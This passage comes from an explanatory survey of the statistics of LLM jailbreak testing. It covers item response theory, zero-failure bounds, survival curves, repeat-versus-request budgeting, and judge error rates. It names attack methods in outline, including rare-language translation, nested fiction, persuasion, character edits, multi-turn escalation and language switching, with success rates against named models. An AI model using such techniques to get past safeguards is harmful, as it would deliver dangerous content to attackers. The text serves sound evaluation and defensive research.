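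Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this on models they had left out when fitting the curves. About ten adaptively chosen items estimated the full scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18–34% less error than ten random items. Both methods use 97–99% fewer items than the full benchmarks, so the benefit of adaptive choice is the smaller error. The reduction in error shrank to 4–21% with 25 items. With 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

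*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) also found large but uneven savings. On AIR-Bench 2024, rankings of ten held-out models based on six adaptively chosen items out of 5,694 had an average correlation of 0.91 with the full test's rankings, compared with 0.73 for six random items. On HarmBench, random selection worked just as well. This does not necessarily contradict the result from Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, who compared errors in scores, not rankings.

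A few attempts can also predict a model's overall susceptibility to jailbreaks. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, sent 2,622 attack prompts to 79 models. A Rasch model used the results of five random prompts to predict the whole set's success rate against a new model, with an average error of 12.5 percentage points. Combining this prediction with the raw success rate and with information about models that respond similarly reduced the error to 10.8 points.

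Adaptive tests are less suited to measuring the rare successes that a persistent attacker exploits. An attempt at p = 1% provides only about 4% as much information about v as one at p = 50%, so an efficient test will mostly use requests that succeed often. The tester then has to rely on the shape of the curve to estimate p for requests that rarely succeed. If v − b = −7 and a = 1, the predicted p is 0.09%. If a is actually 0.8 for that request, p is 0.37%, four times as high. Wang and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one of their nine models refused it on 20–80% of attempts, which excludes any prompt that all nine almost always refused.

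Very safe models may also lie beyond the range of the scale. Wang and colleagues' nine reference models ranged from 0.76 units on the vulnerable side of zero to 1.05 on the safe side. An adaptive test placed a new model, Falcon-H1R-7B, at 4.91 on the safe side. Using all the original prompts gave 3.60, and adding 47 prompts chosen to suit that model gave 3.28. Between the first and last estimates, the odds that any given prompt succeeds differ fivefold.

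Spagliardi and colleagues present the method's ability to separate very safe models as an advantage. On a set of 1,000 human-written adversarial dialogues, 67 of 77 models responded safely more than 95% of the time, yet their estimated levels ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. But a model that scored 99.9% gave only one unsafe response, so a single mistake by the judge could change its estimated level considerably.

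### When one level is not enough

Summarising a model by a single v assumes that models differ in only one relevant way. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found three factors, which counts against this assumption for safety as a whole. Spagliardi and colleagues note that even within harmful requests, a model may resist direct requests but be vulnerable to instructions hidden in the material it reads. One way to relax the assumption, used in *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026), is to give each model and each item a position in a shared space as well as a level. A model is then more likely to answer an item correctly when their positions are close, so two models at the same level can have different strengths.

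A single level for each model can predict its refusal rates poorly on particular prompts, as data from Wang and colleagues show. They ran an automated search for prompts that each model refused about half the time, then calculated the refusal rates that the shared scale predicted for those prompts. For harmful requests, the typical difference between the predicted and observed rates was 16–34 percentage points, depending on the model. Chance alone would produce a difference of about 8 points with 40 attempts at p = 50%. For a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1, the scale predicted an average refusal rate of 83% on prompts that the search had picked because the model refused them about half the time. Luck in the selection may explain some of that difference, but an attacker who searches for one model's weak points will also do better than its general level suggests.

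A further assumption, local independence, is that once v and b are known, the outcome of one request gives no information about the outcome of another. Requests that share a topic or an attack template can easily violate it, and so can repeated attempts at the same request. If a model has an unusual weakness for one request, all 40 attempts at it reflect that weakness, so they are not 40 separate pieces of evidence about v, and the reported uncertainty can be far too small. When Wang and colleagues added the 47 new prompts for Falcon-H1R-7B, its estimated level moved by 0.32 units, about ten times the stated standard error of 0.03. The levels of two other models moved by only 0.07 and 0.01. Takayama and Shimizu reduce this problem by treating all the responses to an item as one cluster when they calculate the uncertainty in a model's level.

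The requests must also keep the same properties from one group of models to the next. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this by splitting their models in half and fitting each half separately. On average, the 25 AdvBench requests with the highest a in one half kept only 28% of that value in the other. Adding assumptions that discourage extreme estimates raised this to 68%. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that such values describe the group of models tested and are not fixed properties of the requests.

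A developer can change a request's resistance by training a model to refuse it. Suppose a model has p = 4.7% on each of 100 published requests, and its developer then trains it never to answer 80 of them. If the tester keeps the old values of b, the model's estimated v falls by about 1.65 units. This lower v implies an ASR@20 of 17% for a new request as hard as the original ones, but the true figure is still 62% if the training did not carry over to new requests.

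The choice of a also affects how much each failure counts. Birnbaum showed that, once the properties of the requests are known, the estimate of v depends only on a count of the successes, each weighted by its request's a. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI tests, points out that two models with the same accuracy can therefore receive different levels. In a safety test, a success on a request that separates models poorly adds little to the estimate of v, however dangerous the answer is.

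Because the Rasch model weights every success equally, its estimate of v also ignores how successes are distributed across requests. Models A and B from the earlier comparison both had a per-attempt rate of 2%, but A's successes were spread evenly over 100 requests and B's all came from two. After 100 attempts at each request, both would have about 200 successes, so a Rasch model with fixed values of b would give them the same v. Yet an attacker who can choose the request needs one attempt to get an answer from B and an average of 50 to get one from A. Person-fit would flag B as unusual, but an attacker or developer would need the counts for individual requests to find the two that B answers.

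## What can be concluded when no attempt succeeds?

For many requests, no attempt succeeds. A model that has refused a request 100 times in a row may never answer it, or may answer it on the next attempt. Engineers who certify reactor protection systems and flight software face the same uncertainty because the systems they test rarely fail, and they have studied what can be concluded from a series of tests with no failures.

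### Failure on demand and the rule of three

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes several ways to measure the dependability of a critical computer system. It suggests using the failure rate for a system that constantly controls a dangerous process. For a system that acts only in an emergency, such as one that shuts down a nuclear reactor, it suggests the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the system doesn't work when the emergency comes.

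A model's refusals are more like the shutdown system. Each attempt at a harmful request is a demand, a harmful answer is a failure, and p is the probability of failure on demand. The number of attempts up to the first harmful answer corresponds to the time to first failure.

A run of n attempts contains no success with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes, so a tester can rule out any p that would produce one less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper limit:

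p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the limit is close to 3/n once n is above about 30. This approximation is called the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

| Clean attempts on one request | Upper limit on p |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
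| 10,000 | 0.030% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% |

After 100 failed attempts, p may still be about 3%, and at that value another 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. Showing with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 failed attempts in a row. Some reports give a two-sided 95% interval, which calculates the upper limit with an error probability of 2.5% instead of 5% and raises it to about 3.7/n after n failed attempts. As *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the lower limit stays at zero until a harmful response appears. An error bar based on a bell curve is useless here because its formula gives a margin of zero when there are no successes.

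The upper limit is a worst case, not a best guess. Littlewood and Strigini prefer to start from a prior belief about the failure rate and update it. If every failure rate is equally likely at the start, a system that has run for some time without failing has a 50:50 chance of running that long again. Similarly, if every p between 0 and 1 is equally likely at first, then after 100 attempts without a success, there is about a 50% chance of at least one success in the next 100.

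That prior is pessimistic for a tester who has already seen how p varies across similar requests. With the Beta distribution used for forecasting and α = 0.4, the chance of a success in the next 100 attempts is only about 24%. But this lower figure comes mostly from the prior, not from the 100 failed attempts. Littlewood and Strigini give an extreme example. To conclude from 1,000 failure-free hours that a program has a 50% chance of lasting a million, an engineer would have to believe before the test that the chance was 46%.

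The results for other requests also limit how vulnerable the requests with no successes can be as a group. Suppose that 30 requests in a set of 100 have no successes after 100 attempts each. Any one of them could have p = 3%, but it is very unlikely that all 30 do. A request with p = 3% has only about a 1 in 20 chance of no successes in 100 attempts, so it would take roughly 600 such requests to produce 30 with none, and the set has only 100.

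The strength of a clean record as evidence depends on which failure rates the tester wants to tell apart. Kaur considers the 520 requests in AdvBench, treated as independent. A clean record is about 14 times as probable at a failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%, so it is good evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as probable at 0.05% as at 0.1%. When failures are that rare, a single harmful response is stronger evidence than a clean record.

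### Survival curves and censored requests

A test set usually contains some requests that succeeded and others that never did. Testers may have tried the unsuccessful requests different numbers of times because a budget ran out or a provider closed an account. These requests are censored, meaning that their first success would have come at some unknown later attempt. Counting them as permanent refusals makes the model look safer than it is, and dropping them makes it look more vulnerable than it is.

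Medical researchers have the same problem when patients leave a trial alive. Their usual solution is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, published in 1958. At each attempt number where a success occurs, it takes the share of requests still in the test that did not succeed, and multiplies these shares together. Suppose a tester starts with ten requests:

| Attempt | Requests in the test | Event | Estimated share unbroken |
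|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 succeeds | 9/10 = 90% |
| 8 | 9 | 1 succeeds | 90% × 8/9 = 80% |
| 20 | 8 | testing ends for 3 | 80% |
| 35 | 5 | 1 succeeds | 80% × 4/5 = 64% |
| 80 | 4 | 1 succeeds | 64% × 3/4 = 48% |
| 100 | 3 | testing ends for 3 | 48% |

The estimate of ASR@100 is therefore 52%. Treating the three requests whose testing ended at attempt 20 as permanent refusals would give 40%, and dropping them would give 57%. The method needs only the number of the first successful attempt, so a tester can stop there, whereas the formula that counts successes among n attempts requires running all n.

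The estimate is reliable only if the reason for stopping is unrelated to how soon an attempt would have succeeded. If the tester gave up on those three requests because the refusals looked firm, 52% is probably too high. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, state a similar condition for their method. The number of attempts may depend on the prompt, but the tester must not adjust it after seeing the responses.

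Davidov and colleagues predict how many attempts a new prompt will take to produce a failure. They trained a predictor on 500 responses to each prompt in one half of a large collection, then corrected its predictions using other prompts. They aimed for 90% of new prompts to go at least as many attempts as predicted without a failure. In a test where Llama 3.2 1B completed sentences and a classifier flagged toxic text, the share came close to 90%. The guarantee holds on average across prompts, so a developer can't select the prompts with the longest predictions and assume that 90% of those will meet them.

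### Counting strategies instead of attempts

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) used survival curves to measure how readily AI agents carry out harmful tasks. The test set had 176 prompts, made from four versions each of 44 tasks in AgentHarm, a public collection. An automated attacker pursued each task through a conversation of up to ten turns. If that failed, it started again with a new strategy, trying up to ten strategies in all. Time on the curves is the number of strategies tried, so one step can involve ten queries to the model.

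Using up to ten strategies in English, the attacker succeeded on 85% of prompts with Qwen3-Next, 68% with DeepSeek-V3.2, 60% with Gemini 3 Flash, 44% with GPT-5.1 and 29% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testing stopped at the same point for every prompt on which the attacker had not succeeded, so the Kaplan–Meier curve is identical to a plain plot of the any-success rate. The survival framework adds two other measures.

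One measure, restricted mean jailbreak discovery, adds up the share of prompts broken after one strategy, after two, and so on up to ten. A model that ends with 50% of prompts broken scores 5 if they all broke on the first strategy and 0.5 if they all broke on the tenth.

The framework also gives a hazard, which is the chance that the next strategy works on a prompt that has withstood all the earlier ones. Hazards are easy to misread when requests differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all requests have p = 50% and half have p = 1%. The hazard falls from 25.5% on the first attempt to 2.6% on the sixth because most of the easy requests have dropped out, although no request has become harder. Talokar and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing hazards within the same task. For Qwen3-Next, attacks in Telugu had between 0.44 and 0.74 times the hazard of attacks in English. For Gemini 3 Flash,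 attacks in Urdu had between 1.18 and 2.08 times the English hazard. GPT-5.1 showed no clear difference between languages.

An attacker who could switch among seven languages succeeded on 77% of the prompts for GPT-5.1, against 44% in English alone. But seven languages allow up to 70 tries instead of ten, and the study did not test 70 strategies in English, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the languages.

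### More requests or more repeats?

A tester who can afford 1,000 attempts could make one attempt at each of 1,000 requests, or 100 attempts at each of ten. For estimating the mean per-attempt rate, the variance of the result is

[Var(p) + E(p(1 − p))/n]/m,

where m is the number of requests and n the number of attempts at each. Var(p) measures how much p differs between requests, and E(p(1 − p)) is the average chance variation within a request. More repeats reduce only the chance variation, while more requests reduce both terms. With the total number of attempts fixed, the variance is lowest at n = 1, as *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) shows for a similar average.

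The design that best estimates the mean provides the least information about any single request. In the table below, p has a mean of 10% and a variance of 0.03, so E(p(1 − p)) is 0.06.

| Design | Standard error of the mean rate | Upper limit on p for a request with no successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 requests, 1 attempt each | 0.9 points | 95% |
| 100 requests, 10 attempts each | 1.9 points | 26% |
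| 10 requests, 100 attempts each | 5.5 points | 3.0% |

In practice, differences between items can account for most of the variance in results. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes about 80% of the variance in one general-knowledge test to the items. The study's planning method therefore added new items first, and added new prompt wordings only when the items ran out.

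New requests also cost money, because somebody has to write and check them. If a new request costs as much as r attempts, the variance for a given budget is lowest when n is about the square root of r·E(p(1 − p))/Var(p). In the example above, r = 50 gives ten attempts per request. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) shows that if the tester cares only about a fixed list, the variance between items disappears once the test includes every item, and only repeats can then improve the estimate.

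Repeats are still essential for estimating ASR@k and for learning about the requests with the smallest p. *Position* recommends Neyman allocation, which gives more repeats to the questions whose outcomes vary most. The tester first makes a few attempts at each question, then divides the remaining budget in proportion to the standard deviation of each question's results. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that a small first round can make this less efficient than dividing the budget equally.

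The method fails when successes are rare. A request with p = 5% has a 60% chance of producing no successes in ten attempts. Its estimated standard deviation would then be zero, so the method would give it no further attempts. Yet it has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

A safer plan is to choose at random which unbroken requests to keep testing. Suppose a tester makes ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests and 700 remain unbroken. The tester then picks 70 of these at random and continues each to 1,000 attempts or its first success. If 42 of the 70 are still unbroken, the estimated share of all requests unbroken is 70% × 60% = 42%, so ASR@1,000 is about 58%. This takes fewer than 80,000 attempts, whereas continuing with all 700 could take about 700,000. The Kaplan–Meier method is valid here because chance alone determined which unbroken requests left the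 test early.

### Why repeats need clustered error bars

Treating ten attempts at each of 100 requests as 1,000 independent results understates the standard error. In the example above, it gives 0.9 points when the correct figure is 1.9. Attempts at the same request share its p, so a tenth attempt at one request adds much less information about the average than an attempt at a new request.

The survey statistician Leslie Kish expressed the loss as a design effect, 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between two attempts at the same request. Here ρ is 0.03/(0.03 + 0.06), or one third, and the design effect is 4. The 1,000 attempts therefore give an estimate of the mean only as precise as single attempts at 250 different requests would.

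To get a standard error that allows for repeated attempts at the same request, the tester averages the attempts at each request, takes the standard deviation of those averages and divides it by √m, where m is the number of requests. Miller (2024) brought this kind of analysis to language model tests in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, and *GYROval* (2026) quotes Miller's warning that pooling repeated answers breaks the assumption of independent draws. According to research that *GYROval* cites, even this method tends to give error bars that are too narrow when there are fewer than about 50 groups, which here are requests.

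Related requests need the same treatment. In simulations in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), accounting for groups of related questions made the standard error 1.4 to 2.1 times as large on average. Talokar and colleagues report a margin of error of ±5.1 percentage points for their 85% result on Qwen3-Next, which is about what 176 unrelated prompts would give. But their 176 prompts consisted of four versions of each of 44 tasks. If the correlation between versions of a task were 0.5, the margin would be about ±8 points.

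Clustering matters even more when nothing succeeds. In the biology test by Weidener and colleagues, seven models each refused 15 harmful requests five times. If a model's 75 refusals were independent, the 95% upper limit on its average p would be 3.9%. But if the 15 requests are a sample from a larger pool, as many as 18% of the pool could succeed every time, and a sample of 15 would still miss all of those requests 5% of the time. For any single request, five refusals leave a 95% upper limit of 45%.

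A published result may not include enough detail to correct for this. Kaur gives the example of the model card for Claude 2, a 2023 model. The developer sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and flagged four prompts. Readers can use these figures to estimate the share of prompts with a problem (0.33% to 3.09%, at 95% confidence), but they can't calculate the rate per response without knowing how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

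### How rare a failure can testing rule out?

Littlewood and Strigini were writing about requirements far stricter than any for language models. The usual standard for civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. An engineer with no prior knowledge would need to see a billion failure-free hours, about 114,000 years, to conclude that there was an even chance of another billion. Better statistical methods would not help, because there is too little evidence.

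They also found that fixing faults as they appear gives diminishing returns. In tests of one command and control system, the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Engineers find and remove the most frequent faults first, so the remaining faults are rarer and each repair improves reliability less. A developer who trains a model against each jailbreak that testers find should see the same diminishing returns. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so unsuccessful jailbreak attempts on the old version of a model don't automatically count as evidence about the new one.

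An attempt on a language model takes seconds, so making 30,000 attempts at one request is realistic, and several studies have already made 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say they never set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. They note that faster computers have made very long simulated tests possible, and that the main doubts are then about the equipment that runs the test and whatever decides if each result is correct. In a jailbreak test, the judge makes that decision.

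Designers can work around the limit by building a system that doesn't need such a reliable component. Under guidelines for the British nuclear industry, they had to assume that critical software fails at least once in 10,000 demands, however good its test record, so they had to add separate protection. Filters around a language model serve the same purpose. But Littlewood and Strigini warn that backup systems rarely fail independently, because an input that is hard for one is often hard for the other. If a model and its filter each fail on 10% of attempts, 1% of attempts would get past both if the failures were independent, but up to 10% could if the same wordings defeat both.

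### When an attacker chooses the demands

Littlewood and Strigini stress that predictions from a test hold only if the test cases are statistically representative of real use. This condition is harder to meet for jailbreaks than for a reactor's shutdown system, because attackers search for the conditions under which the model fails to refuse.

Suppose one wording in a million always gets an answer, and a tester tries 30,000 wordings at random. There is a 97% chance that none of them will succeed, in which case the tester can use the rule of three to conclude, correctly, that a random wording succeeds less than 1 time in 10,000. But an attacker who finds a wording that works, or copies one from somebody else, will succeed on every attempt. Kaur states formally that a clean record on one distribution of prompts places no upper limit on the failure rate under another, unless some assumption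 links the two.

The analogy works best for people who ask for something harmful and perhaps ask again. A tester could sample requests like theirs, although existing prompt collections may not be such samples. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the test prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Most of the queries were ordinary, so this doesn't show how closely the test prompts resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks.

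The same calculation also applies to a deliberate attack if a demand is defined as one complete run of a stated method, however many messages it involves. Kaur calls such a run a campaign. Ten separate campaigns would have to fail before the tester could conclude that the chance of another succeeding is below 26%.

A failed campaign is informative only if it would probably have succeeded against a weaker model. In Kaur's example, a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so it is nine times as likely to fail against an acceptable model. If unsafe models gave harmful responses to 0.1% of prompts and acceptable models to 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response to provide as much evidence as that one failed campaign. If the campaign instead broke 85% of acceptable models, it would be only 1.5 times as likely to fail against an acceptable model.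 A tester can estimate the 90% figure by running the same campaign on a model already known to be vulnerable. Estimating the rate for acceptable models is harder, because the tester must first establish that a model is acceptable.

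## How far can a judge's mistakes distort the result?

A judge that sometimes marks a refusal as a harmful answer does little damage to a single-attempt test. If it makes this mistake on 1% of failed attempts and the model never complies, the measured success rate is 1% instead of 0. The any-success rate suffers far more, because one false success is enough to count a request as broken. Let f be the judge's false positive rate, the share of failed attempts that it marks as successes. Over k attempts, the chance of at least one false success is

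1 − (1 − f)^k.

If the judge's false positive rate f is 1%, a perfectly safe model would appear to have an ASR@100 of 63%. Cutting f to 0.1% lowers this to 9.5%, but it reaches 63% again after 1,000 attempts.

The formula assumes the judge is equally likely to err on every request. If its mistakes cluster on a few requests, they distort the result less. Suppose f is 10% on ten requests out of 100 and zero on the rest. The average is still 1%, but the false ASR@100 is only 10%.

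Missed successes distort ASR@100 less than false positives do. If a judge misses a quarter of the harmful answers at random, the measured ASR@100 is roughly what a perfect judge would find after 75 attempts. The all-success rate is more sensitive to missed successes. If a jailbreak works every time and the judge misses 5% of harmful answers, there is only a 60% chance that the judge will count ten attempts in a row as successes.

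### Two equally safe models with different scores

For single attempts, Chouldechova and colleagues express the effect of both kinds of error in one line:

E(ASR) = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α).

E(ASR) is the success rate the test will produce on average. Here α is the true probability that an attempt succeeds, not the exponent used in forecasting. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge labels as successes, and FPR is the false positive rate, written f above.

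They consider two systems that both have α = 50%. The judge is right about 80% of the responses from each, yet the first system scores 46% and the second 60%. These figures imply a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second:

0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46

0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60

The judge misses more successful attacks on the first system and counts more failed attacks as successes on the second. Its accuracy is 80% on both, so a reader given only that figure would have no reason to doubt the 14-point gap.

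False positives dominate when real successes are rare. If the true success rate α is 1%, and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, the measured success rate is 5.9%, and about 85% of the counted successes are false. If the developer halved α, the measured rate would fall only to 5.4%.

A judge's error rates vary with both the system and the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that Claude 2.1 had a distinctive way of responding safely, which two judges often mislabeled as harmful, though they rarely made this mistake on other models. Strings of odd characters in an attack can make a model write confused text, which some judges also mislabel as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each system and each attack.

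### One attack, 96% or 2.7%

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026) shows how much judges can differ. The study ran eight attacks on three open models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B), using 50 requests from AdvBench, and scored the responses with three judges. Keyword matching counts a response as a success if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases. A fine-tuned classifier gives each response a risk score. A language model, Qwen3 30B, uses StrongREJECT's written criteria to judge whether the response refuses and how specific and convincing it is.

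One attack translated the requests into languages that are rare in training data. Across the three models it succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) under keyword matching, 94 (62.7%) under the classifier and 4 (2.7%) under the model judge. It ranked first of the eight attacks under keyword matching and the classifier, and last under the model judge. The researchers read the 50 final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts such a response as a success because it contains no refusal phrase, even though it doesn't help the attacker.

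The classifier was sometimes stricter than the model judge. An attack that wraps the request in nested fiction never succeeded under the classifier, but succeeded 37.3% of the time under the model judge. Without human labels for each response, the study can't show which was wrong. The model judge may also have been biased towards some attacks. It gave its highest score, 52.7%, to a persuasion attack whose prompts had been written by the same model, Qwen3 30B.

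For the repetition experiment mentioned earlier, the researchers sent the 50 requests to Llama 2 unchanged, 100 times each, at a temperature of 0.8. When they had sent each request only once, none had succeeded under any of the three methods. After 100 attempts, the share with at least one success was:

| How the responses were scored | Requests counted as broken |
|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 100% |
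| Fine-tuned classifier | 80% |
| Model judge | 50% |
| Informal manual review | about 42% |

Keyword matching can reach 100% even if it is fairly accurate on individual responses. With an f of 5%, more than 99% of requests would get a false success within 100 attempts.

Some responses without a refusal phrase were incoherent text containing words from the request. The researchers therefore leave open how much of the increase reflects harmful answers that the model usually suppresses, and how much occurs because repeated sampling produces more incoherent text that passes the judge. They think the 50% and 42% figures suggest that suppressed answers play a real part, but call this a hypothesis. The manual review supports it only weakly, because it relied on one researcher's subjective judgement. But if 42% is roughly right, keyword matching was wrong about more than half of the requests.

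### Repeating the verdict instead of the attempt

Requiring several harmful verdicts seems like a natural way to reduce false positives. In May 2026, Monteuuis and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm proposed a rule called Consistency for Attack Success, which counts a jailbreak prompt as successful only if all k verdicts are harmful. They applied it to four attacks and five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using two versions of the classifier Llama Guard as judges.

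As k rose from 1 to 10, the success rate fell by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations compared. For an attack in which a second model refines the prompt, it fell from 96% to 80%. When the judge's temperature was set to zero, the success rate stayed flat as k rose, so the judge's randomness caused the entire decline.

In an example from their paper, seven of ten responses are clearly harmful, and the judge marks each of the other three as harmful half the time. If the judge scores each response once, the measured rate of harmful responses can be anywhere from 70% to 100%, with an average of 85%. If it scores each response ten times and all ten verdicts must be "harmful", a borderline response is counted as harmful only about one time in a thousand, so the rate drops to about 70% even though the target model's behavior hasn't changed.

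The drop therefore measures how many responses the judge is unsure about, not how reliably the prompt works on the target, although the paper presents the rule as a test of both. In places the paper describes the target as writing a new response for each verdict. Perfectly flat curves would then be surprising, because the target was sampling at a temperature of 0.5 and should have refused some of the time. Repeated verdicts on a single saved response would explain the flat curves better.

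To measure the target model's consistency, a tester needs to sample k new responses to the same prompt and get one verdict on each from a deterministic judge. The tester can then measure how much variation the judge adds by judging some of those responses several times at the judge's usual temperature.

The sizes of the drops are also uncertain. The paper gives the number of prompts as 10 in one place and 1,000 in another. If there were 10 prompts, each run five times as the paper describes, a 12-point drop would be six runs out of 50.

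A deterministic judge is still worth using, because it takes no extra work and lets others reproduce the result. In the most extreme case, an attack that escalates over several turns scored 86% at k = 10 with the judge's temperature at 0, and 32% with it at 1. But a deterministic judge can still be wrong, and it will repeat the same error each time it judges the same response. In the example with three borderline responses, it would give each of them a fixed verdict, and the rate could settle anywhere from 70% to 100%.

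### How often are current judges wrong?

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, tested six published judging methods against human labels in September 2026. One test set has 400 responses, including refusals. The other, JailMeter-Eva, has 330 responses from GPT-4o mini and leaves out explicit refusals. People had marked 73 of the 330 as successful jailbreaks. JADES, which splits a request into weighted sub-questions and scores how well the response answers each one, was the most accurate method on both sets. Its false positive rate was 5.8% on the first set and 3.9% on the second.

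*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced the 330 responses earlier in the year and used them to test older methods with a different judge model. The error rates below follow from the scores in the two papers.

| Method | Judge model | Failures marked as successes | Successes missed | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | Qwen3.8 27B | 3.9% | 8% | Mu |
| StrongREJECT | Qwen3.8 27B | 5.8% | 11% | Mu |
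| JailbreakBench | Qwen3.8 27B | 11.7% | 25% | Mu |
| JailMeter | GPT-4o mini | 1.9% | 5% | Huang and colleagues |
| StrongREJECT | GPT-4o mini | 3.3% | 74% | Huang and colleagues |
| HarmBench (prompted) | GPT-4o mini | 20.6% | 19% | Huang and colleagues |
| JailbreakRadar | GPT-4o mini | 90.7% | 1% | Huang and colleagues |

The StrongREJECT criteria missed 11% of successes with one judge model and 74% with another. The error rate therefore depends on both the criteria and the judge model, and a tester who changes the model has to measure the error rate again. JailMeter's creators measured its low error rates on their own data, and in Mu's test it did worse than JADES.

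Some of these errors come from different definitions of success. The human labels on JailMeter-Eva required a complete, clear answer to the original question. JailbreakRadar also counts incomplete answers and expressions of willingness as success, so its verdicts were bound to differ from many of those labels.

The rates can't be used directly as f in 1 − (1 − f)^k either, because most failed attempts end in a plain refusal, which judges recognise easily. Suppose that 5% of failed attempts produce something other than a refusal, and that the judge errs on 3.9% of those, the rate for the best method in Mu's comparison, and never on refusals. Then f is about 0.2%, and a perfectly safe model would have a false ASR@100 of 18%, rising to 86% after 1,000 attempts.

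On 100 human-labelled responses in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), keyword matching marked 53.2% of failed attacks as successes, compared with 4.8% for a GPT-4 judge. Both missed 13.2% of successful ones. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) found that judges disagreed substantially in 22 of the 25 attack categories in Garak, a widely used program that automatically tests models for weaknesses. The choice of judge could move a reported score by up to 33% in either direction.

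Mu's data are in English and come from models several generations old, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. There is less evidence on newer models, but it also shows that a judge's errors vary by model. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that a judge's false positive rate ranged from 0% to 4.6% across three recent models, and that it missed 24.7% of successful attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Do long attacks mainly collect false positives?

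Two papers from overlapping teams seem to disagree about how much of repeated sampling's success comes from the judge's mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for responses that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. The responses came from four open models under five attacks. The labels gave the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that really are harmful.

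In one comparison, an attack that makes random character edits had the highest success rate. It was allowed up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gave the judge more chances to make a mistake. When Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision on that attack, the random-edit attack fell from first place to last.

Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller effect in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*. Two people graded 400 flagged responses. Precision was 59% for responses from single-attempt tests and 54% for requests on which the judge had flagged only one of many responses. Correcting for this low precision hardly changed the any-success rate. For an attack that searches for effective character strings, the correction lowered ASR@50 on Llama 3.1 8B from 65% to 62%.

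Much of the difference comes from the number of flagged responses per request. If each flagged response has a 54% chance of being genuine, a request with one has a 54% chance of being truly broken, and a request with three has a 90% chance. Most of the requests that Beyer and colleagues counted as broken had several. Multiplying by the precision is the right correction for an attack that stops at the first flagged response, since each request then has only one, but it overcorrects when several responses are flagged.

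The milder correction also has a weakness, because it treats the judge's mistakes on a request as independent. A judge that misinterprets a request may wrongly flag all three responses. Schwinn and colleagues found that judges often shared such misinterpretations, and that on some requests they agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong. A panel of judges therefore protects against errors less than it seems to. Two independent judges that each wrongly flag 1% of failures would both flag the same failure only once in 10,000, but judges that make the same mistakes could both flag it nearly once in 100.

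The "coin flip" in the title refers to the accuracy of four further judges, which were right only slightly more than half the time on a balanced sample of the labelled responses. That sample contained only responses that one judge had already counted as successful jailbreaks, rightly or wrongly, and none of the plain refusals that make up most of a normal test. The result shows that a second automated judge is poor at separating real jailbreaks from the first judge's false positives, not that judges are right only half the time on all responses.

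### Checking and correcting the count

The most direct remedy is for a person to check every success the judge counts. If the reviewer rejects one, testing of that request has to continue. Otherwise the request gets fewer attempts than the others, as happened in the experiment by Hughes and colleagues. With 100 requests, 100 attempts at each and f = 1%, a reviewer would have to reject up to about 100 false successes, which is manageable. With 10,000 attempts at each request, there could be about 10,000 false successes.

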